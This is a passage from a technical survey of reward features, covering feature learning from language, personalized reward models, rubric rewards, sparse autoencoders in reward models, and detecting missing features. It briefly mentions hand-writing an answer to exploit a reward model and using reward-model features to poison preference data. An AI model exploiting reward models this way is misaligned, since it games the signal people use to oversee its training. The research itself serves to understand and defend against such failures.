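The researchers paired 148 new people with the artificial learners. Over ten rounds, the pragmatic learner averaged 42.8 percent of the best possible score, the literal learner 34.7 percent, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations 35.0 percent. Human learners averaged 44.3 percent, but they had some extra help because they could see their score. In a separate test that used only descriptions, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

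So assuming that people mention what matters can help a great deal when learning from real comments. But the live result combines both assumptions, and reading "pink circles" as praise may account for much of the gain. The game also suited the second assumption. The teachers could see every object's value, and the robot only had to find a good corner, so undervaluing a harmless object barely affected its performance. A household robot that marked down everything its owner had not mentioned would soon wrongly infer that she dislikes having the laptop kept dry, because she had never brought it up.

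### Features proposed by a language model

All these methods need a list of named features to start from. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to extend the list. Their method, ALGAE, starts from a person's demonstration and repeats a loop:

1. Fit weights for the current features with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and compute the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
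2. Compare this trajectory with the demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
3. Otherwise, give the language model both trajectories, a description of the task and the scene, and the list of current features. Ask for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. Ask the language model to write code that computes this feature from the raw state, add the feature to the list, and return to the first step.

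If two features are missing, the loop should find them one after the other. Adding them one at a time also keeps the list short, since the loop stops once the current features explain the demonstration.

The researchers used GPT-4o and tested the method on a simulated arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. Each state consisted of 97 numbers. They compared ALGAE with three baselines: asking the language model for all the features at once, asking it for the weights as well, and learning a reward from the raw state. The scores below are for scenes in which the relevant object had moved. They range from 0 for the worst trajectory under the true reward to 1 for the best possible one.

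| Missing feature | ALGAE | Features all at once | Features and weights | Raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mug upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The gain was large for the laptop but close to zero for the person. Peng and colleagues inspected the baselines and found that the language model tended to add many irrelevant features. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, for instance, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the room. ALGAE's lead over the baseline was larger on this robot than in simulation.

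People only gave demonstrations. To decide when to stop, the program measured the distance between the two trajectories using the true features, which would not be available to a robot in a home. A person could instead watch the robot and say whether it was doing the right thing, but Peng and colleagues left that test for later. They also note that the method works only when the features the language model identifies as important match those that matter to the person. Some reward models for text similarly use language models to score answers on named attributes.

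### From objectives to weights

Two methods from 2026 start from a written description of the task and need no demonstrations. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) divides the work into three steps.

The designer first turns objectives into measurements. They list everything the system should achieve, then ask why each item matters, repeating the question until they reach the most basic reason. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, which the designer can measure as trip duration in seconds. Passenger discomfort is harder to measure, and the designer may have to use a passenger's satisfaction rating.

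The second step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and assigns each measurement a cost. The reward covers a measurement if it includes that measurement or covers all of its direct causes. For example, suppose route length and traffic together determine trip duration. If measuring duration has a cost of 3 and measuring each cause has a cost of 1, the designer should include the two causes, for a total cost of 2. In larger graphs, the designer must find the set of measurements with the lowest total cost that blocks every path from the root causes to the measurements that matter. Shi and Knox prove that this is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

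However, replacing an effect with its causes can leave the reward unable to express some preferences, even when the graph correctly shows that the causes determine the effect. For example, trip duration is distance divided by speed, but the reward is a weighted sum of features, and no weighted sum of distance and speed ranks trips in the same order as duration.

The third step finds the weights, again with their length fixed at 1. Each answer to a comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the method chooses the next question so that its plane passes through the centre of the remaining region. With two features and positive weights, the region is a quarter circle. The first question asks whether a unit of uprightness is worth more than a unit of laptop distance, which cuts the quarter circle at 45 degrees. If it is, the second asks whether she would give up 0.41 units of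 uprightness for one unit of distance, which cuts at 22.5 degrees. After seven questions, the remaining region spans less than one degree.

The program asks such exact questions by making up pairs of outcomes with the required difference in features. With n features, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the acceptable error. Making the acceptable error ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of questions per feature.

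The paper reports no experiments. The answers come from an "oracle", which could be a human expert or an algorithm, and the guarantee assumes that the oracle is always right. Each new plane cuts through the remaining region, so some weights survive whichever answer the person gives. The answers therefore can never conflict, which Shi and Knox present as an advantage. But if she makes a mistake, the method discards her true weights for good, and no later answer will expose the error. This does little harm on a close call, since her true weights lie just outside the surviving region, but a careless answer to an easy question can leave the estimate far off. A Bayesian posterior could recover from such a mistake.

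### Imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also asked about made-up outcomes and tested the idea. Their two-stage method, EARS, is meant for settings such as public health, where trying bad policies to collect comparisons would be slow or dangerous.

In the first, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list possible objectives, drop those that the available data cannot measure, and write a Python function for each of the rest. They also guess the range of each feature's total over an episode. For example, a lockdown level between 0 and 4 over 192 time steps gives a total between 0 and 768.

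In the second stage, the program randomly draws a value for each feature from its range. The resulting list of numbers, φ(τ), represents an imagined trajectory that contains no states or actions. The program considers only pairs of these trajectories that differ in one or two features, because these should be easier to judge, and asks about the pair for which plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions. It then refits the weights and repeats.

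In place of people, a formula derived from the true reward answered the questions in one set of tests, and Gemini 3 answered them in the other after reading a description of the objectives. The researchers then ranked 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. They tested three tasks (lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway traffic), each with two true rewards.

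For insulin, with 2,000 noisy answers from the formula, EARS scored 0.74 on the first true reward and 0.71 on the second. A reward written entirely by Gemini from a very detailed description scored 0.21 and 0.84. When Gemini answered the comparisons using a more realistic description, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89, while a reward Gemini wrote from the same description scored 0.27 and 0.79. EARS did better in nearly all the tests where Gemini answered the comparisons, but worse on one of the traffic rewards. A language model therefore seems better at judging specific trade-offs than at writing the weights that would produce those judgments.

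Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that EARS needed no more answers than two methods that learned from real trajectories. That comparison is less informative because the other methods received random pairs and trained neural networks, while EARS chose its questions and fitted a simple weighted sum. The formula that supplied the answers also had an unusual advantage, since the researchers had fitted it to the designed features using the same 500 trajectories that they later used for the evaluation. They measured only rankings and never trained a policy on the learned rewards, so they would have missed a failure like that of the spinning Reacher arm.

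### Irrelevant features and impossible questions

A language model can easily list features that all sound reasonable, but when there are only a few demonstrations, each unnecessary feature adds another way to explain the behaviour by accident. Made-up comparisons offer some protection because the program can vary each feature separately, even features that always change together in real movements.

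When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and drew values for the raw observations instead, the two insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. They think the program kept using up questions on irrelevant measurements because the plausible weights for those varied most.

Drawing features separately also produces combinations that cannot occur, such as an epidemic that infects almost nobody despite months without restrictions or immunity. To judge such an outcome, a person has to imagine how it could happen. She might assume that a vaccine exists, and her answer would then depend on something the model does not include. Even a sincere answer can mislead if her true reward is not exactly a weighted sum, because the weights will partly fit situations that never arise. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the pairs towards familiar outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell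 and colleagues say it remains an open question whether people can reason about such trajectories at all.

People's stated reasons may also differ from what determines their choices. Basu and colleagues report, for example, that the drivers who preferred a car less aggressive than their own driving had believed they wanted one that drove like them. Someone with that belief might repeatedly name speed as the deciding feature when her choices depend on the distance to other cars. This mistake would not average out over many questions as random ones do. The formula for feature queries treats each reason as separate evidence about the same weights, so a consistent misjudgment makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

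A robot can check for this by asking for some comparisons without reasons and testing whether the weights learned from reasons predict them. The driving study came close to such a test when its participants chose between the two finished cars. They preferred the one trained partly on their reasons, so those ten people's reasons about seven simple features were probably accurate enough to help.

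## Features in reward models for language models

An engineer designing a reward for a robot arm can compute many features from joint angles and object positions. For a language model's answer, which is text, nobody has a formula that computes whether it is accurate or kind. Ordinary reward models for language models therefore leave the features implicit. Such a reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. It takes a prompt x and an answer y, and applies the same weights for everybody to the thousands of unnamed features in its last hidden layer.

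Researchers have tried to make reward features explicit by learning a small set that many people share, by asking a language model to score named attributes, and by searching trained models and datasets for features that already influence the reward.

### Shared features, personal weights

One set of weights works badly when people disagree. Suppose half of all users prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.2. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts that a random user will prefer A with probability 0.55, so it picks A, which suits users 55 percent of the time. If it could distinguish them, it could pick A for the first group and B for the second, which would suit users 85 percent of the time.

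Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let everyone share the features but give each rater h her own weights:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

They call this a reward-feature model. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, and replaced its last layer with d outputs, one for each feature. Each training comparison carries an anonymous label for the rater who answered it, and the predicted probability that she prefers y to y′ is

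σ(w_h · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)))

Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss. Each answer changes only the shared network and the weights of the rater who gave it.

Learning several features becomes useful when there are many raters. Katz and colleagues found extra learned features redundant for a single driver, but raters with different weights lead the model to learn different features. The number of features, d, still needs to be chosen carefully, because with too many the model can fit each rater separately and learn little that applies to other raters.

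For a new user, the engineer freezes φ and fits only w_h to a few of the user's comparisons, using the same logistic regression as for hand-written features. As in any other learned model, the individual features are not uniquely determined.

### More raters or more answers

Barreto and colleagues also ask how far the loss on the training answers can be from the loss over the whole population of users. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of answers from each. For any one fixed model, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

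(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within is the variance of the loss among one rater's answers, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of the average loss from one rater to the next.

Collecting more answers per rater reduces V_within/n but not V_between, so some error remains even with unlimited answers from the same people. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

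With a fixed budget of k = mn answers, the bound becomes

g/3m + √((g/3m)² + 2g(V_within/k + V_between/m))

The term V_within/k depends only on the budget, and everything else falls as m rises. The bound is therefore lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. For example, with δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01:

| Raters | Answers from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
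| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

This is only a rough guide to collecting data, because minimizing an upper bound need not minimize the actual error, and it ignores the cost of recruiting people. A single answer also provides almost no information about a rater's 32 weights. To apply the theory to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of w_h as part of the model. This requires a separate batch of answers from each person, so "one answer per rater" means one answer in addition to that batch.

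If everyone has the same preferences, personal weights bring no benefit, and the more flexible model may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Tests on simulated users

The main experiments used prompts and answers from a version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with 60,829 training pairs. Formulas computed 13 features of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model never received the 13 features and had to learn its own.

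With 60 training raters and ten answers from each new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted the choices of 500 new users with 70.5 percent accuracy. An ordinary reward model reached 62.6 percent, and refitting its last layer for each user raised that only to 62.9 percent, so features trained on average opinion seem to have lost much of what distinguishes one user from another. Two models that learned non-linear features on top of a frozen language model did worse, at 55.4 and 52.4 percent.

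Ten answers were close to the minimum needed. Accuracy was 58.9 percent after five answers, lower than the ordinary model's, and 79.0 percent after 90. A prior centred on the average rater's weights might prevent the low accuracy when there are few answers.

The team also gave ten of a user's past choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, and asked them to predict the next one. Both models did no better than guessing. In another test, the user cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini was right 63.4 percent of the time without examples and 62.0 percent with ten, so it seems to have relied on its own standard for a good answer. Newer language models may use the examples better.

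Simulated users with 13 exact likes and dislikes are an easy case for a weighted sum. In a more realistic test, public reward models stood in for users, and the learned features matched or beat the baselines in most cases after 50 answers. But the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, and no individual person took part.

### LoRe and a formatting error

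*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed nearly the same model at about the same time. It keeps a pretrained reward model frozen and learns a matrix that turns its 4,096 hidden features into a few basis rewards. Each user's weights on these must be non-negative and add up to 1. The name is short for low-rank reward modeling, where "low-rank" refers to representing everyone's preferences with only a few basis rewards.

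On PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, LoRe predicted new users' choices with 93.3 percent accuracy when their preferences were very diverse, compared with 86.4 percent for an ordinary reward model fitted to the same data. These users were weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. PRISM was a harder test because it contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. LoRe's reported accuracy for new users on PRISM was 71.0 percent, compared with 61.0 percent for the ordinary model, with fewer than four examples per user on average.

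An error in LoRe's released code has since undermined these results. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected one reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. This punctuation was a spurious feature that perfectly identified the rejected answer, in the held-out test set as well as the training data. With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model. The LoRe team told Eldagla, Rane and colleagues privately that the bug had affected the published figures.

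The restriction to non-negative weights causes a separate problem. With one basis reward, LoRe can't represent two users who want opposite things. Eldagla and colleagues therefore allow negative weights and split them into a shared part and a personal part:

w_h = w̄ + δ_h

One basis reward with signed weights gave 89.0 percent accuracy on simulated users with opposed tastes. LoRe performed at chance with one basis reward and needed two to reach 88.8 percent.

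Setting every δ_h to zero then measures how much personalization contributes. On Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The whole gain over the pretrained reward model, about 3 points, came from the shared weights. Results for PRISM were similar. For new users, personal weights fitted to five answers were 1.2 points worse than the shared ones, and more answers did not make them better.

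The people in these datasets may still want different things. Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data and recovered it, which shows that the method can find a strong personal signal when its inputs contain one. But those inputs were the frozen features of a reward model trained on average opinion, and Barreto and colleagues had found that refitting such features to each user gained almost nothing even when users differed sharply. Training the whole network on PRISM with rater labels would better test whether real people's disagreements can be learned.

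### Attributes with names

Neither method names its features, so a user can't look up what her weights mean. Compositional preference models, which Go, Korbak and colleagues introduced in 2023, start with named features. A designer lists attributes such as relevance, readability and factual accuracy, and writes a question about each. A language model answers each question by scoring the response, and a logistic regression on people's comparisons fits the weights.

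In 2024, Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, which needs no separate question for each attribute. They trained a single network to predict existing ratings of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. A second, smaller network chooses the weights from the prompt:

R(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) φⱼ(x, y)

If the weights depend on the prompt, safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in a request for a poem. But no single list of weights then describes the reward, so a reader has to inspect the weights for each prompt.

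*Compositional preference models* still depended on a list of features chosen by a designer. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced that list with an automatic search for 50 features described in ordinary language. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, "includes educational content" had the largest weight, 0.283. On a dataset of Reddit replies, "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of 0.170, and "provides minimal detail and context" had a weight of −0.172. These two features overlap, so the reward counts much the same thing twice, and neither shows whether people wanted the detail or merely the length.

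### Rubric items as features

"Factual accuracy" means different things for a medical question and a history essay, so a rubric lists new criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the list from the question and a reference answer. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. Another language model then judges which items an answer satisfies. Each verdict is a feature with the value 0 or 1.

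Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. The table shows an invented rubric and the verdicts on three answers. A 1 for the pitfall means the answer avoids it.

| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
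| Pitfall: recommends a dose anyway | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward if the pitfall is a deduction** | | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| **Reward if the pitfall is a veto** | | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 |

The deduction follows the formula in *MetaRubric* (2026), which subtracts the weight of any pitfall an answer falls into and divides by the total weight of the other items. For C this is (9 − 4)/9. The veto follows *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images in which a confirmed pitfall cancels all other credit. The judge's verdicts are the same in both rows, but C comes second under the deduction and last under the veto.

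No fixed weight on the pitfall can reproduce the veto, because the number of points lost depends on how many other items the answer satisfies. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a weighted sum can distort both the ranking of answers and the apparent importance of each criterion. It presents an algorithm that assumes only that satisfying more criteria never lowers the score. The algorithm's guarantees match those of linear regression up to a constant factor.

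The language model that writes these rubrics also sets their weights, whereas a compositional preference model estimates its weights from people's comparisons. If the language model writes two items that both check for a bleeding warning, the warning counts double. *CDRRM* (2026) describes such redundant and overlapping items as a common fault of generated rubrics. To avoid them, it derives the items from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer, which ties them more closely to people's preferences.

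Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate how much each item should count from the verdicts themselves. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which a student's answers are evidence of an underlying ability. In its standard form, an answer of quality θ satisfies item j with probability

pⱼ = σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))

where bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. If mⱼ is the verdict, the slope of the log-likelihood is Σⱼ aⱼ(mⱼ − pⱼ), so each item counts in proportion to aⱼ. An item that good and bad answers satisfy equally often has an aⱼ near zero and drops out.

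Yazdani and colleagues report gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on hard medical and scientific criteria. They can also skip some rubric items, so they need fewer calls to the judge. But they assume that all the items reflect one underlying quality. That is doubtful when a rubric includes both brevity and completeness, since more complete answers are often longer.

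### Features inside a reward model

Designers and rubric writers can only list attributes that they think of. Sparse autoencoders look for features that a network has already learned. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations at one layer of a language model, turns it into a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros, and then reconstructs the original list from it. With the notation of *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), the first step is

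f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is here the list of activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of non-zero entries small. Each entry of f is then active for relatively few texts. If a particular entry is active mainly for texts about privacy, a researcher can name it "privacy".

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model with 7 billion parameters and listed the features that raised or lowered its scores most. The researchers then used the list to write by hand a "jailbreak" answer designed to exploit the reward model.

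Later work built the sparse features into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the reward from these features, so each one's contribution is visible. GPT-4o suggested names for features after reading texts in which they were active. Features associated with human preference included one for structured mathematical or programming content and one for privacy and responsible communication.

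*SparseRM* (2025) keeps only the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. For a test of truthfulness, four of its ten strongest features directly concerned whether a statement was correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another was "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Jokes are often untrue, but a reward that relies on this feature could penalize an accurate answer for being funny.

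The names given to features also need checking. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting texts for six concepts, then used each model's texts to compute a direction in the reward model's features for each concept. The average cosine between the two versions was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so the reward model could appear to reward or penalize repetition depending on which language model had written the examples. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found only modest differences in feature activity between its two classes of text, and does not claim that the features cause the behaviour.

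### What the preference data reward

A sparse autoencoder can also describe a dataset before anyone trains a reward model on it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
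2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ. Another checks the description on 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't predict their activity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature changes the chance of winning, with the difference in word count as a control.

The first two steps show, without using people's choices, which preferences a dataset could reveal and which features it would leave underspecified.

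The third step revealed several preferences that few developers would want a language model to learn. In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and voters chose the answer that complied. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Combining the two datasets, as developers often do, would give a reward model contradictory evidence about the same feature.

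In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

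A method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) helps identify this kind of error by measuring a feature's effect separately in each cluster of similar data. It keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. An engineer can then see whether people dislike a feature in particular contexts or whether it goes with rejected answers everywhere.

### Removing an unwanted feature

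Movva and colleagues tested whether they could correct the preference against refusals. They found the Arena pairs in which the feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25 percent, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark didn't change significantly.

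The reward model still chose the wrong answer on more than half of the safety questions. Swapping labels also overrules the people who voted, so the developer has to decide which preferences count as mistakes. *SAFER* (2025) demonstrates the risk in such tools by using safety features found inside a reward model both to clean preference data and to poison it.

Length is a more common unwanted feature and harder to remove. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to score length itself, and a language model trained on that reward becomes verbose. ArmoRM subtracts part of its verbosity score from each of the other attributes, just enough to bring their correlation with verbosity to zero. For a single reward r and a length ℓ, the correction is

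r′ = r − λℓ, where λ = Cov(r, ℓ) / Var(ℓ)

Suppose each extra 100 words is associated with 0.5 more reward on average. Subtracting this lowers the reward of a 400-word answer from 3.0 to 1.0 and that of a 200-word answer from 2.2 to 1.2, so the shorter answer now scores higher. This is right if the extra 200 words were padding, but wrong if they explained something the user needed. The correlation is also zero only on the answers used to set λ. A language model in training may produce much longer answers, for which the correction is too weak or too strong.

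Movva and colleagues control for length when they estimate the effects of other features. They note that without this control, features resembling length appear among the preferences. The control makes the description of the data clearer, but it doesn't remove the effect of length from a reward model trained on the same data. Their relabelling experiment targeted refusals, so its success provides little evidence about length.

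Longer answers are not favored in every dataset. On 66,540 pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that the answer with more words won 50.8 percent of the time, so a standard length penalty would do more harm than good there. Some users may also want long answers, in which case length belongs in their personal weights. Movva and colleagues found a similar division over format in Community Alignment, where most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this one feature improved prediction slightly, by up to 1.1 points on the measure described below, after 16 conversations. Fitting a whole set of unnamed personal weights on the same dataset had brought no improvement.

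### Accuracy, readability and exploitation

The studies measure accuracy against different baselines, so the rows of this table are not comparable. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Explicit features | Test | Result | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 learned features, ten answers per new user (Barreto and colleagues) | Simulated users | 70.5% | 62.6% |
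| Shared weights on learned features (Eldagla and colleagues) | Community Alignment | about 67% | 64.0% |
| 32 features with descriptions (Movva and colleagues) | Average over preference datasets | AUC 0.672 | AUC 0.766 |

The ordinary model in the second row was not trained on Community Alignment, which may explain the difference. Only the last row compares readable features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. In that comparison, the readable features achieved about two thirds of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. Part of the gap comes from the text embeddings, which probably don't record whether an answer is correct. The researchers excluded mathematics and coding for that reason, and including them would probably widen the gap.

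The reward model in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) uses a few specialized components at a time, and it adapted to new users better than all the alternatives tested. However, the test used five simulated users, each a weighted combination of ten reward models, which suits a model that also combines separate components. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that accuracy on individual users' preferences did not consistently rise with model size, and that adding a profile of the user helped some models but not others.

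There is less evidence on whether explicit features make a reward harder to exploit. Go and colleagues reported in 2023 that compositional preference models were more robust than ordinary ones when used to select the best of many answers. Barreto and colleagues ran a similar test with up to 40 answers per prompt, and the advantage of personal weights over the ordinary model grew with the number of answers. Selecting the best of 40 answers puts only mild optimization pressure on a reward compared with reinforcement learning.

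Rubrics are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, and their weak point is the judge that decides whether an answer satisfies each item. For example, the judge can accept a vague mention of bleeding risk as a warning. *MetaRubric* calls such undeserved credit "vacuous credit" and tests for it by removing the required evidence from an answer and asking the judge again. If the verdict stays at 1, the feature function is wrong. An engineer can run this check on every rubric item, but an ordinary reward model gives only a single score, so it has no separate items to check.

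## Detecting missing and poorly taught features

When a reward model is missing a feature, the weights on its other features absorb part of the missing feature's influence. The model can then predict a person's choices well until something in the setting changes.

### Bias from a missing feature

Suppose a person cares about two features, with true weights w₁ and w₂, but the model has only the first. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in the two features within a pair of movements. If d₂ is on average r times d₁, then the average difference in reward for a given d₁ is

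w₁d₁ + w₂(r d₁) = (w₁ + r w₂) d₁

In the linear approximation, the fitted weight on the first feature is therefore about w₁ + r w₂. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose the true weights in the mug example are 1 for distance to the laptop and 2 for distance to the person, but the robot has no feature for distance to the person. On the training desk the laptop stands right in front of her, so a movement that passes one metre further from the laptop also passes 0.8 metres further from her, on average. The fitted weight on laptop distance is then 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. If she did not care about the laptop, it would still be 1.6. More comparisons at the same desk would reduce the uncertainty in the fitted weight without correcting the error.

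Now someone moves the laptop to the far side of the desk, so moving the mug one metre away from it brings the mug 0.8 metres closer to her. Her true reward falls by 0.6 per metre (1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6), but the robot calculates a gain of 2.6 and carries the coffee towards her. A reward model for text with no feature for completeness would overrate length in the same way.

A missing feature distorts the weights learned for other features even when it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose one movement in every pair is a metre further from the laptop than the other. In half the pairs that movement is also a metre further from the person, and in the rest it is a metre closer. She chooses it with probability σ(3) = 0.95 in the first half and σ(−1) = 0.27 in the second, or 0.61 overall. A model with only the laptop feature fits a weight of 0.45 instead of 1, because her choices seem less consistent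 than they are. This apparent inconsistency is also how a missing feature can be detected.

### Apparent rationality

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applied this idea to people who push a robot arm to correct it. If the robot has no feature for what a person wants to change, her push looks irrelevant because it is a poor way to achieve anything the robot knows about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the method to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

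Engineers usually fix β, the factor for a person's consistency. Here the robot infers it together with the weights. The probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w · φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β w · φ(τ′))

where the sum runs over the possible trajectories τ′. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the best trajectory. The weights again have length 1, so that values of β are comparable between candidates.

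Suppose the arm can make three movements. The first stays low over the table, the second stays far from the laptop, and the third does neither but keeps the mug away from the person. The robot has a feature for each of the first two movements, equal to 1 for the matching movement and 0 otherwise. It has no feature for the third. It considers two sets of weights and two values of β, all equally likely at first.

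| Candidate | Posterior after she shows the first movement | Posterior after she shows the third movement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low, β = 5 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Stay low, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Avoid laptop, β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Avoid laptop, β = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

After the first movement, the most probable explanation is that the person is consistent and wants the mug low. After the third, the robot assigns a 98 percent probability to a low β, but it has learned nothing about the weights. If β looks low under every candidate, the feature list is suspect.

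A real robot arm has too many possible trajectories to sum over, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500, each planned to do well under a random set of weights. They tested 19 sets of weights with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The robot flags a problem when the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. They suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated demonstrations.

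### What twelve people demonstrated

Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

The method worked as intended in two cases. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a task for which the robot had no feature, all the weights came out about equally probable and β took its lowest values.

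It failed when the researchers repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some people's movements away from their bodies now also kept the cup far from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop. This is the same bias from a missing feature, since the true weight on the laptop was zero. When a correlated feature explains the input well, β stays high and the robot doesn't detect that a feature is missing. Other people took the shortest path around themselves and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did produce a low β.

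The opposite error appeared when people had to keep the cup close to the table, for which the robot did have a feature. The researchers had defined it as the sum of the cup's distances from the table along the whole path, so the best movement drops straight down and then stays low. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural, and the robot interpreted this as noise. One highlighted demonstration left the weights unclear, though all twelve together pointed to the correct ones. The feature function did not match what these people understood by "close to the table", so they were arguably not clumsy, and a low β can also be a sign of a wrongly defined feature.

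### Judging a push in real time

Comparing every candidate takes too long while a person is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the effort she wastes. Let u be her push, and let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of joints she can act on and λ expresses how much she dislikes effort.

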